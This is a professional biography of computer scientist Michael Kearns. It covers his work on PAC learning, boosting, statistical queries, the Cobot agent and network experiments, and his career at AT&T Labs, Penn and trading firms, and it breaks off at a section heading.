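# Michael Kearns: A Professional Biography

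## Harvard and the question behind boosting, 1985 to 1991

Michael Kearns is an American computer scientist who helped found the theory of machine learning and has since worked on its uses in economics, finance and social science. He is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, where he holds the National Center Chair and is founding director of the Warren Center for Network and Data Sciences. Since June 2020 he has also been an Amazon Scholar, an academic who works for the company while keeping a university post.

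According to his university page, Kearns studied mathematics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, graduated in 1985, and took his doctorate at Harvard under Leslie Valiant, who had published a mathematical definition of learning in 1984. He spent time away from Harvard at Santa Cruz in 1987–88, with the learning theorists David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth, and at Merton College, Oxford, in the spring of 1988. He finished his thesis in May 1989. MIT Press published a revised version as *The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning*, in which Kearns thanks AT&T Bell Laboratories for financial support during his graduate years. The same laboratory hired him in 1991.

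Kearns then held two postdoctoral posts, one hosted by Ron Rivest at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science and the other by Richard Karp at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. Rivest co-invented RSA, the public-key cipher that the best-known part of Kearns's thesis relies on.

### Valiant's definition of learning

Valiant came to the subject from the theory of algorithms. In a 2011 interview with Communications of the ACM, he recalled being puzzled that people in artificial intelligence worked so confidently with such ill-defined concepts. He wanted to specify what an algorithm must achieve to count as a successful learner. He said the definition had to be quantitative because no real problem remains if data and computation are infinite.

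His answer is called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". The learner, an algorithm, receives examples drawn at random from some source, each with a label showing whether it belongs to a category. It must produce a rule for labelling further examples from the same source. The rule may make some mistakes (hence "approximately"), and the learner may occasionally fail altogether because it drew a very unrepresentative set of examples (hence "probably"). The learner must run quickly and work for any source.

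The formal definition uses two numbers. The accuracy parameter ε is the error rate the user will tolerate in the final rule, and the confidence parameter δ is the tolerable chance of ending up with a worse rule. A class of rules is PAC learnable if a single algorithm, for every rule in the class, every probability distribution over the examples, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, outputs a hypothesis with error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the hidden rule. Kearns uses separate distributions for positive examples (members of the category) and negative ones, which does not change what can be learned in polynomial time.

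The thesis illustrates all this with lions. Suppose that yes-or-no attributes describe every animal, and that the true rule for lions is a conjunction: is a mammal, is large, has claws, and has four legs. Valiant's algorithm starts with a hypothesis that requires every attribute and also its opposite. It then examines only lions and removes any requirement that some lion fails to meet. The first lion eliminates "can fly" and "can speak", and the first lioness eliminates "has a mane". With n attributes, a permitted error of ε and a permitted chance of failure of δ, (2n/ε)(ln 2n + ln 1/δ) lions are enough. For ten attributes, a 10 percent error and 95 percent confidence, that comes to about 1,200. Cutting ε tenfold multiplies the number by ten, while cutting δ tenfold adds only about 460 lions.

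Kearns also uses the lions to show why the definition needs both parameters. Midget lions may exist but be so rare that none appears in the training sample. The learned rule will then wrongly require "is large", but it will misclassify only animals that rarely appear, and ε allows for that small error. Or every lion in the sample may happen to be able to walk on two legs. The rule will then include that ability as a requirement and misclassify most lions it is later applied to. Such an unrepresentative sample can't be ruled out, so δ bounds its probability.

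### The eavesdropper as learner

Conjunctions are easy to learn. The centrepiece of the thesis, joint work with Valiant, concerns classes of rules that are not.

Leonard Pitt and Valiant had shown that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can efficiently learn certain simple logical formulae if it must state its hypothesis in the same form as the target. The same formulae become easy to learn if the algorithm can use a richer form, so the result is partly about notation. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had proved a hardness result for hypotheses of any form, but it applied to polynomial-size Boolean circuits in general, a far more powerful class than the ones learning theorists were then trying to settle. Kearns and Valiant wanted to prove that even simple rules were hard to learn, whatever form the hypothesis took.

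They found it in public-key cryptography. Alice publishes a program for encrypting messages to her and keeps a private key for decrypting them. Bob uses the program to send her a message, and Eve intercepts it. Eve can run the program too, so she can encrypt any message she likes and record the ciphertext alongside the original. Each such pair is a labelled example of decryption, and she can make as many as she has time for. If an efficient algorithm could learn decryption from these examples, Eve could use it to read Alice's mail. So if the cipher is secure, decryption is not learnable, even though it is a compact rule that anyone with Alice's short private key can carry out.

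A small example of RSA shows the learning problem. Alice publishes N = 33, which is 3 × 11, and the exponent e = 3. To encrypt a number, Bob cubes it and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, so the message 5 becomes 125 and then 26. Alice can work out her private exponent, d = 7, because she knows the two factors. She decrypts the message by raising 26 to the seventh power and taking the remainder, which is 5. The learner only has to predict the last binary digit of the message, which is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Eve can produce as many training examples as she likes. Encrypting 2 gives her 8 with the label 0, 4 gives 31 with the label 0, and 7 gives 13 with the label 1. Given 26, her learner must answer 1, because 5 is odd.

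With a modulus of 33 she could tabulate every case, but this is hopeless for a modulus hundreds of digits long. Asking for only one digit does not make her task easier. Kearns relies on a theorem by Alexi and colleagues that anyone who can guess the last digit even slightly better than chance can efficiently recover the entire message.

One step remained, because raising a number to a large power takes many operations in sequence, and Kearns and Valiant wanted to show that *simple* rules are hard to learn. They therefore included the repeated squares of the ciphertext in each example. For 26, these begin 26, 16, 25, 31 (the first, second, fourth and eighth powers, modulo 33). Eve could have computed them herself, so they give her no new information, but they leave Alice with much less to compute. Her exponent 7 is 1 + 2 + 4, so she multiplies 26, 16 and 25 to get 10,400, and the remainder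 on division by 33 is 5. A Boolean formula of modest size, an expression made of "and", "or" and "not", can do this kind of multiplication.

An efficient learner for small Boolean formulae would therefore break RSA. With some further steps, the same holds for finite automata (machines that read a string symbol by symbol and have a limited number of internal states) and for constant-depth threshold circuits. In these circuits, which Kearns describes as simplified neural networks, each gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on. Similar constructions show that such a learner would also factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, such as 33. They are named after Manuel Blum, one of the three teachers Kearns lists as his most inspiring, along with J. W. Addison and Micali.

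These theorems are conditional on RSA being secure or factoring being hard. Nobody had proved either, although decades of effort had produced no efficient method for breaking RSA or factoring large numbers. The theorems also concern the worst case. The examples that defeat the learner are encrypted numbers chosen for that purpose, and an algorithm that fails on them may do well on other data. Kearns addressed this limitation in a chapter on algorithms that succeed when the examples come from a uniform distribution. The method worked only for classes of rules complex enough to perform multiplication. It did not apply to formulae in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of several "ands"), whose learnability Kearns named as perhaps the most important open problem in the model.

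### The gambler's version

The hardness proofs rule out mediocre learners as well as good ones, because a slight edge in guessing the last digit is enough to break RSA. This turned out to matter more than the proofs themselves. To state it, Kearns and Valiant had to define a mediocre learner, and they called the notion weak learning. A weak learner must still cope with every distribution and succeed with high probability, but its hypothesis need only have error below 1/2 − 1/p, where p is some polynomial in the size of the problem. This means it must beat a coin flip, but by a margin that may shrink as the problem grows. In the 2011 interview, Valiant described this as essentially a gambler's version of PAC learning.

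The Hypothesis Boosting Problem, which Kearns (1988) named in *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, is whether weak learning is any easier than strong learning. If some class of rules has a weak learner but no strong one, the model contains distinct grades of learnability. Otherwise, there must be some way to turn any barely useful algorithm into an excellent one. The paper is a nine-page project for a machine learning class, dated December 1988, in which Kearns promises only "initial and modest progress".

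Part of that progress was locating the difficulty. Kearns observed that the obstacle is computation rather than data, because given exponential computing time, any class that is weakly learnable from a polynomial number of examples is also strongly learnable from a polynomial number. He also showed that weak learning does not imply strong learning if the learner has to face only certain distributions. Suppose a labelling problem that cryptographers believe to be no easier than predicting coin flips is given two extra points with obvious labels, which together turn up 1 percent of the time. An algorithm that knows those two points and guesses on everything else is right 50.5 percent of the time, and under the cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better. Any proof that weak learning implies strong learning would therefore have to use the fact that a weak learner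 works on *every* distribution.

Kearns built a counterexample to the obvious way of boosting a weak learner, which is to run it many times on the same source and let the resulting hypotheses vote. He thought the idea plausible enough to deserve refuting. His example has five yes-or-no variables, x1 to x5, and the hidden rule is "x1 is 1". The weak learner is a version of the lion algorithm that stops early. It starts by requiring all five variables to be 1, drops any variable that is 0 in a positive example, and stops as soon as its hypothesis accepts noticeably more than half of the positive examples. Only four positive examples occur, with probabilities .51, .24, .24 and .01.

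| Positive example (x1 to x5) | Probability | Variable it strikes out | Share of runs that strike it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10111 | .51 | x2 | all |
| 11011 | .24 | x3 | 32% |
| 11101 | .24 | x4 | 32% |
| 11110 | .01 | x5 | about 2% |

In a typical run the first example is 10111. The learner drops x2, finds that its hypothesis now accepts 51 percent of the positive examples, and stops because that meets the standard for weak learning. Every run ends as soon as 10111 appears, and none ends earlier, because without that example the learner cannot get past 49 percent. A run drops x5 only if the rare example 11110 comes up first, which has a probability of .01/.52, or about one in 52. (Kearns put the share of runs that keep x5 at 99 percent or more. It is nearer 98, which does not affect the argument.) Nearly all the hypotheses therefore reject 11110, and so does their majority, however many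 runs there are. The error of the majority vote never falls below .01, so voting cannot achieve arbitrarily high accuracy.

Kearns claimed no more than that, but his numbers support a more negative conclusion. A hypothesis accepts 11011 only if its run struck out x3, which happens in just 32 percent of runs. The majority vote therefore also rejects that example, along with 11101. It accepts only 10111, which leaves it at 51 percent, the same as the most common single run.

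Voting does help in a different setting, which the thesis calls group learning. Given a large batch of animals that are either all lions or all non-lions, a rule that is right 51 percent of the time on each kind can almost always tell which batch it is, because its errors on separately drawn animals average out. Hypotheses trained on the same source make their errors on the same examples, so combining them does not cancel those errors.

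Changing the source of examples might work instead. Kearns called this idea filtering. After each run, the learner is trained again on examples that the earlier hypotheses got wrong. He could prove that this succeeds in one special case, where the learner's hypotheses accept every positive example and reject at least some small fraction of the negative ones. Each later run uses only the negative examples that every earlier hypothesis accepted, and the final rule accepts an example only if all the hypotheses accept it. If each run rejects a tenth of the remaining negatives, fewer than 1 percent of the original negatives remain after 44 runs.

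Kearns had no proof for weak learners in general, but the project closes with three candidate algorithms, all of which end in a majority vote. They differ in which examples they pass on to the next run: those that all previous hypotheses got wrong, those that most got wrong, or those that one previous hypothesis, picked at random, got wrong. Kearns planned to discredit these algorithms or, "hopefully", to prove one of them correct. He noted that even the smallest improvement, from a slight edge over guessing to a somewhat larger one, was still an open question.

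### Schapire's answer

Robert Schapire, a doctoral student at the MIT laboratory where Kearns became a postdoc, proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990) that weak and strong learnability are equivalent when the learner must succeed under every distribution. There had been reason to expect otherwise, since Kearns and Valiant had shown that one natural class of rules, the monotone Boolean functions, is weakly but not strongly learnable when the examples come from a uniform distribution. Schapire credited Kearns and Valiant with the concept of weak learning and with the question, and cited Kearns's class project for a convincing argument against simple voting.

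Schapire's method also filters the examples. He trains a first hypothesis on the original source. For the second, he flips a coin to decide whether to supply an example that the first gets right or one that it gets wrong, so that the first is right exactly half the time. The 1988 proposals lacked this balance. A learner that sees only the first hypothesis's failures can score perfectly by contradicting it, without learning anything new. On a balanced source, neither agreeing with the first hypothesis nor contradicting it helps, so the learner can do better than guessing only by finding new information. He trains the third hypothesis on examples on which the first two disagree, and then takes the majority vote of the three.

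If each hypothesis has error a on its own source, the vote has error of at most 3a² − 2a³ on the original one. Three hypotheses that made their mistakes independently would give the same figure, so the filtering achieves what plain repetition could not. An error of 40 percent drops to about 35. Schapire then treats the whole procedure as a better learner and applies the same construction to it. The error falls from 35 percent to 28, then 20, then 10, then under 3. Five levels can take as many as 243 runs of the original weak learner, which is a lot of computation but still counts as efficient in the polynomial sense.

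Yoav Freund found a more efficient algorithm about a year later. He and Schapire later developed AdaBoost, which keeps a weight on every training example, raises the weights of those that the latest hypothesis got wrong, and combines all the hypotheses in a weighted vote. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave them its 2004 Paris Kanellakis Theory and Practice Award for this work. According to the award citation, quoted in Princeton University's *R. Schapire shares ACM 2004 theory & practice award*, the discovery that boosting is possible dates to Schapire's 1990 paper. Freund and Schapire also shared the Gödel Prize in 2003, according to the National Academy of Sciences.

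Kearns has no part in either prize, and the documents support that division of credit. Valiant told Communications of the ACM that he and Kearns formulated weak learning together, while trying to explain why easy-looking problems such as learning regular languages (the sets of strings that finite automata recognise) had proved so intractable. He attributed the solution, and the technique that came out of it, to successive contributions by Kearns, Schapire and Freund. He also called boosting "perhaps the most powerful general learning method now known", a judgement from 2011, before deep neural networks took over much of the field. Kearns therefore shares credit for the question, and he also ruled out the obvious wrong answer and pointed towards the right kind of method. That falls short of inventing boosting, and the National Academy of Sciences, of which he is a member, more carefully credits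 him with "early contributions" to its theory.

Kearns's thesis did not win the ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award, although MIT Press published it in the award's series. *What I Learned Today*, a 2007 blog post, reproduces a list of winners from ACM's website. The list shows Vijay Saraswat as the 1989 winner, for a thesis on concurrent constraint programming languages, and Kearns below him as a "Series Winner", together with the cryptographer Joe Kilian. Kearns thanks Kilian in the class project for a comment on boosting. Schapire won the award for 1991, the year he and Kearns both joined Bell Labs.

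## Bell Labs and AT&T Labs, 1991 to 2001

Kearns began at AT&T Bell Labs as a researcher in the machine learning group, alongside Schapire and Freund. AT&T split up in the mid-1990s, and his employer became AT&T Labs. By his own account, he ran the artificial intelligence department for his last four years there and also briefly headed Secure Systems Research.

His main theoretical work of the period concerns data with errors. Valiant's definition of learning assumes that every label is correct, and some algorithms depend heavily on that assumption. The lion algorithm in Kearns's thesis drops a requirement as soon as one animal labelled a lion fails to meet it, so a single sparrow mislabelled as a lion would permanently remove "is a mammal" from the rule.

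### Learning from averages

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had formalised the problem of learning from noisy labels in 1988. In their model the examples are accurate, but each label has a fixed probability η of being wrong. This noise rate must be below 1/2, because at 1/2 the labels carry no information. They found an algorithm that learns conjunctions at any rate below that limit. A few isolated successes followed, but nobody had a general way to make existing algorithms tolerate noise. Kearns provided one in *Efficient noise-tolerant learning from statistical queries* (1993), and published the full version in 1998.

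Kearns's statistical query model restricts a learning algorithm to approximate averages over the whole source of examples, so it never sees an individual example. Each query consists of a yes-or-no test that applies to an example together with its label, and a tolerance, α. The reply is an estimate of the probability that a random labelled example passes the test, and it may be any number within α of the true value. An efficient algorithm may make only polynomially many queries. Its tests must run quickly, and its tolerances can't be too fine (1/α must be at most polynomial in the size of the problem). The definition omits the confidence parameter δ because the replies are always within tolerance and the algorithm doesn't depend on a random sample that might be unrepresentative.

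Anyone with correctly labelled data can answer such a query by drawing a sample and calculating the share of examples that pass. About 740 examples are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, and halving the tolerance requires four times as many.

Kearns lists Valiant's algorithm for conjunctions among those that need only modest changes to fit the model. For each possible requirement, a revised lion algorithm would use an estimate of how often a random animal is a lion that fails to meet it. One mislabelled sparrow barely changes these estimates. Ten attributes and their opposites make 20 possible requirements. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 percent and the algorithm drops any requirement whose estimate exceeds 0.3 percent. It always keeps the genuine requirements, because their true frequency is zero. It keeps a spurious one only if that requirement wrongly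 excludes at most 0.5 percent of animals, so together the spurious requirements cause an error of at most 10 percent.

Widespread random mislabelling changes the correlation between a rule and the labels, but by an amount the learner can calculate. Suppose the labels and the rule's outputs are each +1 or −1. Their correlation is the average of their product. If the rule matches the true label on 75 examples out of 100, the correlation is (75 − 25)/100, or 0.50. If 20 percent of the labels are then flipped at random, on average 15 matches become mismatches and 5 mismatches become matches. That leaves 65 matches and 35 mismatches, for an observed correlation of 0.30. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its product, so noise at rate η multiplies the correlation by (1 − η) − η, or 1 − 2η. Here that factor is 0.6, and dividing 0.30 by 0.6 recovers the original 0.50.

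Other queries need one more step, because the label may matter for only some of the examples. For the query "is this a lion without claws?", the answer for any animal with claws is no, whatever its label. If 30 percent of animals have no claws and none of these is a lion, flipping 20 percent of the labels will make 6 percent of all animals look like clawless lions, and an uncorrected algorithm would drop the requirement "has claws". But the learner can count clawless animals without using the labels, so it can calculate that noise contributes 20 percent of 30 percent, or 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points and dividing by 0.6 gives the right answer, zero.

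Kearns's procedure requires only an upper bound below 1/2 on the noise rate η, not its exact value. It runs the algorithm once for each of several closely spaced guesses of the rate and keeps the hypothesis that agrees best with the noisy data. Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies sampling errors, so the number of examples needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2η)². Compared with noiseless data, this is about 2.8 times as many examples at 20 percent noise and 100 times as many at 45 percent.

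Kearns proved that any class of rules that can be learned efficiently from statistical queries can also be learned efficiently from noisy examples, at any noise rate below 1/2. He then showed that nearly every class known to be PAC learnable can be learned this way, although some algorithms had to be redesigned. For example, the standard way to learn a rectangle is to draw the smallest box that contains all the positive examples, but one outlier mislabelled as positive can make that box far too large. Kearns's version divides each axis into strips and works inwards from both ends until it reaches a strip with a significant proportion of positive labels.

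The theorem assumes that errors do not depend on the example. Kearns could allow the noise rate to vary over time, even in bursts of consecutive errors, because shuffling the sample spreads them out. But much real mislabelling probably does depend on the example. If the people labelling the animals tend to mistake lionesses for pumas, for instance, the correction no longer works.

Parity functions cannot be learned in the model even when every label is correct. A parity function equals 1 if a hidden subset of a string's bits contains an odd number of 1s. It is easy to learn from individual examples, because each one gives a linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more equations than the string has bits will usually identify the subset.

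Averages reveal almost nothing about a hidden parity function. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all strings, so a candidate subset that is wrong by one bit has zero correlation with the labels, as does one that is wrong everywhere. Kearns showed that no other query does better. If the strings are uniformly distributed and the target is a random parity function on n bits, the true answer to any fixed query has a variance of at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². For 100 bits, the standard deviation is below 10⁻¹⁵. The same reply is therefore within tolerance for almost every parity function, and polynomially many such replies still leave an enormous number of candidates. Unlike the cryptographic theorems in his thesis, this result does not depend on an unproven assumption.

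Parity also had no known efficient learning algorithm that tolerates noise. Solving the equations means adding them together, which spreads the errors from wrong labels through the whole system. Statistical queries do not quite capture everything learnable from noisy data, though the difficulty with parity had made that seem plausible. Later researchers found an efficient noise-tolerant algorithm for parity functions that involve only the first few bits, slightly more than log n of them, a class that statistical queries cannot efficiently learn.

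The National Academy of Sciences lists the model among Kearns's notable contributions, partly because it later influenced privacy research. Kearns and Umesh Vazirani of Berkeley included a tutorial version of the noise result in *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory*, their 1994 MIT Press textbook for graduate students and researchers.

### The breakup and the AI department

Bell Labs was part of a regulated monopoly. AT&T could add the cost of research to every phone call until a court-ordered breakup in 1984, as MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* explains. In September 1995, AT&T announced that it would split again, this time voluntarily, into three companies. Bell Labs would go to a new equipment maker, later called Lucent Technologies, and AT&T would keep the researchers who worked on communications services in a new organisation, AT&T Labs. Analysts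 quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Restructuring Won’t Affect Role of Research and Development Arm* (1995) expected no further cuts.

About a quarter of the researchers went to AT&T. According to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004), Lucent kept most of the physicists, chemists and materials scientists, while AT&T competed for the computer scientists, mathematicians and speech recognition experts. Kearns went with AT&T, whose new laboratory was in Florham Park, New Jersey.

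In 1997 he took over the AI department there, which Ron Brachman had founded and Henry Kautz had run before him. In a 2005 e-mail to The Star-Ledger's technology writer, Kearns wrote that the department had roughly 15 people, cost more than $2 million a year, and was widely regarded as the strongest AI and machine learning group in the world, or at least level with the best. That is a former manager's opinion of his own group, but it is plausible given that the staff included Michael Littman, Satinder Singh and Richard Sutton, all leading researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Kearns attributed the group's strength to the labs' hiring. Once they had chosen a field they kept recruiting in it, whereas a university department that hires one AI researcher is much less likely to hire another the next year.

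Kearns and Singh devised an algorithm that balances exploring an unknown environment against exploiting what it has learned, and proved that it comes close to the best achievable reward in a polynomial number of steps.

### Cobot

The department also tried reinforcement learning with human users. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes Cobot, a software agent that the team placed in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world with several hundred regular users. Pavel Curtis had started LambdaMOO at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre in 1990. It is modelled on a mansion, and its users move from room to room, talk, and type commands such as "hug" or "comfort" to act on one another. Charles Isbell spent several months there as an ordinary user before the team connected Cobot, which was based in the busy Living Room.

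At first Cobot could answer one or two questions about why it was there, and users directed about 3 of every 1,000 events in the room at it. It then spent a month counting who did what to whom. After that, the team let users query the counts to ask who behaved most like them, or how high they ranked among a friend's playmates. Events directed at Cobot rose to more than 50 per 1,000, over twice the rate for the next most popular character. Users began competing for places in Cobot's rankings, and some complained about the extra noise.

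Until then, Cobot had mostly responded to people. To get it to act unprompted, the team had it choose one of nine actions every few minutes. It could stay silent, start a conversation topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, or start one of two kinds of "roll call", a local word game in which one user announces a sentiment and others join in. Anyone could then type "reward" or "punish", and the software credited the response to Cobot's latest action. Hugs and spankings also counted, but with less weight. The software learned a separate policy (a set of probabilities for the nine actions) for each user and combined the policies of whoever was present, so that one keen trainer could not decide how Cobot treated everyone.

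Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. Users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5 percent. The feedback came from 254 people, of whom 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and 15 responded to 50 or more. For the great majority of these users, Cobot's learned policy stayed close to choosing at random.

Cobot did learn the tastes of a few dedicated trainers. One participant, called User M, responded to 594 actions and liked roll calls, and the policy for User M came to choose them 99 percent of the time. User S, who gave 69 responses, preferred comments on the mood of the room, which the policy for User S chose 38 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent under random choice. When either of them was in the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted noticeably towards that person's preferences.

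Cobot was much worse at learning *when* an action was welcome. It tracked how busy the room was, who was friendly with whom and whether a roll call had just happened, but for most users none of this affected the policy. There were a few exceptions, such as User O, who seemed to dislike roll calls especially when they became repetitive.

The average reward, the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, fell during the experiment. Isbell and colleagues argue that it is a poor measure here because people tire of a novelty and satisfied users stop giving feedback. The behavior of users M and S supports the second explanation, since both responded less often even though Cobot had learned what they liked. It is hard to tell whether the other users were satisfied or bored. The team could not rerun the experiment because it depended on a particular community at a particular time.

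### Cuts, and a year in venture capital

When Isbell and colleagues first wrote about Cobot in 2000, all five authors worked at AT&T's Florham Park laboratory. By the time the full study appeared in 2006, four had moved to universities.

AT&T had lost heavily on cable television and wireless, and its spending on research and development fell from $550 million in 1999 to $254 million in 2002, according to The Star-Ledger. In January 2002 it laid off about 200 scientists, nearly half of the core research staff. By 2004 the groups known for long-term work in AI, machine learning, cryptography and theoretical computer science were gone or nearly so. About 80 percent of the labs' research had once had a horizon of eight to ten years, but managers now wanted results within 18 to 24 months. Some researchers paid their own way to conferences. The company said fierce competition had forced it to put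 business needs ahead of basic science.

Kearns told the newspaper that the labs' motto should be "404 Not Found", after the error message that many searches on their website returned. But in his 2005 e-mail he wrote that AI itself was thriving, that most of the talent had dispersed to universities, and that its concentration in New Jersey had perhaps been an anomaly.

Kearns left AT&T Labs before its layoffs of January 2002 and spent 2001 as chief technology officer of Syntek Capital, a European venture capital firm. In *The intelligent pearl diver*, a profile for the business supplement of Corriere della Sera, Dagnino (2001) described Kearns's job as finding the start-ups of the future, which were now expected to come from artificial intelligence. Kearns dismissed web portals and online marketplaces as outdated and said he was looking for real opportunities with feasible objectives. He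 joined the University of Pennsylvania in January 2002.

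## Penn and the trading firms, 2002 to 2020

At Penn, Kearns became a professor in the Department of Computer and Information Science. He holds the National Center Chair and has secondary appointments in economics and in two departments of Wharton, the university's business school: Statistics and Data Science, and Operations, Information and Decisions. Within months of his arrival he was consulting for Lehman Brothers, and for most of the next 18 years he combined his professorship with work in finance.

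### NETS and the Warren Center

Much of Kearns's early teaching at Penn combined computer science and economics. He taught computational game theory jointly with Wharton in 2003 and ran a 2006 seminar on sponsored search, the auctions in which search engines sell advertising. His undergraduate course Networked Life, which he first taught in 2004, introduces the technical language of network science and applies it to epidemics, social contagion, games of cooperation and collective problem solving. One of its questions is how neighbourhoods and workplaces can be so segregated if six degrees of separation connect everyone.

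Kearns later founded an undergraduate programme in these subjects. It was originally called Market and Social Systems Engineering, according to his Coursera biography, and later became Networked and Social Systems Engineering, or NETS. He probably founded it because a conventional engineering degree covers only the software behind systems such as advertising auctions and social networks, which also depend on how people respond to incentives and to one another. In 2013 he and his Penn colleague Aaron Roth taught a course called Market and Social Systems on the Internet. Ali Jadbabaie was co-director in the early years, according to the Simons Foundation, and Roth and Andreas Haeberlen now run the programme.

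The Warren Center for Network and Data Sciences is the research counterpart to the NETS teaching program. It opened on 18 October 2013 with a public event at the Penn Museum, which Penn Today announced. The idea came out of conversations between Kearns and the donors, Fred and Robin Warren, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn creates new center for network science research* (2013). Fred Warren, a Penn graduate in engineering and business, had co-founded Brentwood Associates, one of the original venture backers of Apple. Kearns co-directs the center with Rakesh Vohra, a professor of engineering and economics.

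Penn Current's *New Penn center sets sights on solving problems of the digital age* (2013) described plans for the center to fund graduate and postdoctoral fellowships, connect people from different disciplines and bring in outside experts. Kearns wanted projects that were excellent science and might also do social good. In the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Launching the Warren Center for Network & Data Sciences at Penn*, he cited research on matching kidneys to recipients, which draws on algorithms, networks and large data sets and has saved lives. The center started with 30 members, including some from medicine, law and communication. By the time of its *Five-Year Report* (2019), it had 65 faculty affiliates, working on subjects from the resilience of financial networks to the wiring of the brain.

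Six of the center's postdoctoral researchers were in Kearns's group. Jamie Morgenstern, Bo Waggoner, Juba Ziani and Grigory Yaroslavtsev later joined university faculties, and Jieming Mao and Travis Dick joined Google Research. Some others at the center worked in fields far from his, such as Chad Giusti, who used algebraic topology to study the structure of neural data.

### Colouring a network by hand

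From 2005 Kearns also ran laboratory experiments in which dozens of students tried to solve a problem together while each usually saw only a small part of it. *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, published in 2006 by Kearns, Suri and Montfort, used graph colouring, in which every node in a network must have a different colour from each of its neighbours. Room scheduling is a problem of this kind, with events as nodes, rooms as colours, and links between events that overlap in time. Finding a colouring that uses the minimum number of colours is notoriously hard, even for a computer that has the whole network in memory.

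The experiment took place in two sessions in January 2006, with 55 Penn undergraduates. In each trial, 38 students each controlled one node and could change its colour at any time, choosing from the minimum number of colours the network required. They had five minutes and could not talk. In one session, everyone earned $5 if the group coloured the whole network correctly. In the other, each student earned $5 if their own node finished without a conflict.

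Four of the six networks were rings, three of them with extra links. The other two grew by preferential attachment, meaning that each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links, which produces a few hubs. The students solved 31 of the 38 trials, half of them within 44 seconds. The table also shows how many colour changes a simple program needed on each network. The program picks a random node in conflict and gives it a colour that none of its neighbours has, or a random colour if no such colour exists.

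| Network | Colours | Average distance (links) | Students' average time (seconds) | Trials solved | Program's colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ring | 2 | 9.76 | 144 | 5 of 6 | 378 |
| Ring with 5 cross-links | 2 | 5.63 | 121 | 7 of 7 | 687 |
| Ring with 20 cross-links | 2 | 3.34 | 66 | 6 of 6 | 8,265 |
| Ring with two leaders | 2 | 2.31 | 41 | 7 of 7 | 8,797 |
| Hubs, 2 links per new node | 3 | 2.63 | 220 | 2 of 6 | 1,744 |
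| Hubs, 3 links per new node | 4 | 2.08 | 155 | 4 of 6 | 4,703 |

(The average times count each unsolved trial as 300 seconds.)

Extra links make each student's task harder, because there are more neighbours to differ from, but on the rings they made the group faster. With two colours, one student's choice determines the correct colour for everyone else, so students on opposite sides of a simple ring can settle on incompatible patterns. The resulting conflict has to move around the ring before it disappears, and cross-links shorten its path. The program, by contrast, solved the simple ring most easily.

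Kearns and colleagues concluded that networks with hubs are harder for people than rings. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the hub networks also needed more colours and one experimental condition produced much of the difference. In that condition, used in a minority of trials, students could see the colours of the entire network. This helped them on the rings, but all four such trials on hub networks failed. Students solved six of the other eight trials on hub networks. On the denser network they solved all four, in an average of 82 seconds, well below the average for the simple ring. The experiment shows more clearly that seeing the whole network can hurt performance. Kearns and colleagues suggest that it may have overloaded the students with information or distracted them from their own part of the task.

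Some students also improvised a signal, switching back and forth between two colours to tell their neighbours that both were free. On 181 occasions, a student with no conflict deliberately created one, often to break a deadlock in the group.

A later series of experiments tested whether a group could agree when its members wanted different things. *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (2009), by Kearns, Judd and colleagues, describes 81 experiments in which 36 students had to agree unanimously on one of two colours, and each earned more for one colour than for the other. In 27 of the experiments, most students preferred one colour, but a minority with the most connections preferred the other. The group reached agreement in 24 of these, always on the minority's colour.

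### Six employers in finance

For most of his time in finance, Kearns worked with Yuriy Nevmyvaka, whom he met through research. Nevmyvaka's doctoral thesis (2005) at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute applied reinforcement learning to electronic trading, and Kearns sat on its committee.

| Dates | Firm | Kearns's role |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2002 to May 2007 | Lehman Brothers | Consultant to, then head of, a team trading the bank's own money |
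| May 2007 to April 2009 | Bank of America | Led a quantitative trading team with Nevmyvaka |
| June 2009 to September 2013 | SAC Capital | Portfolio manager with Nevmyvaka |
| Early 2014 to June 2016 | Engineers Gate | Led a quantitative portfolio team with Nevmyvaka |
| June 2016 to March 2018 | MANA Partners | Chief scientist |
| June 2018 to June 2020 | Morgan Stanley | Led applied AI research with Nevmyvaka |

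The dates come from Kearns himself, but other sources confirm three of the posts. According to a note in his 2006 paper with Nevmyvaka, its authors were in Lehman's Equity Strategies department for part of the work. The Simons Foundation mentions his work with a trading group at SAC Capital, Steve Cohen's hedge fund. Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Hires Ex-SAC Capital Artificial Intelligence Expert* quotes from a staff memo announcing that he would lead the bank's AI research and advise on using the technology across the company. Shen (2018) also reported the appointment in Fortune. Kearns's own account is the only source for his posts at Bank of America, Engineers Gate and MANA. MANA was a young firm when he joined. Manoj Narang, who had founded the high-frequency trading firm Tradeworx, started it in October 2015, according to Institutional Investor's *Wall Street's Nerds*.

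Most of Kearns's work in these jobs is private. He and Nevmyvaka write in *Computational Finance and Algorithmic Trading Papers by Michael Kearns and Yuriy Nevmyvaka* that they published papers on only some of their projects. Two of these papers show the kind of problem they worked on.

### Selling shares by a deadline

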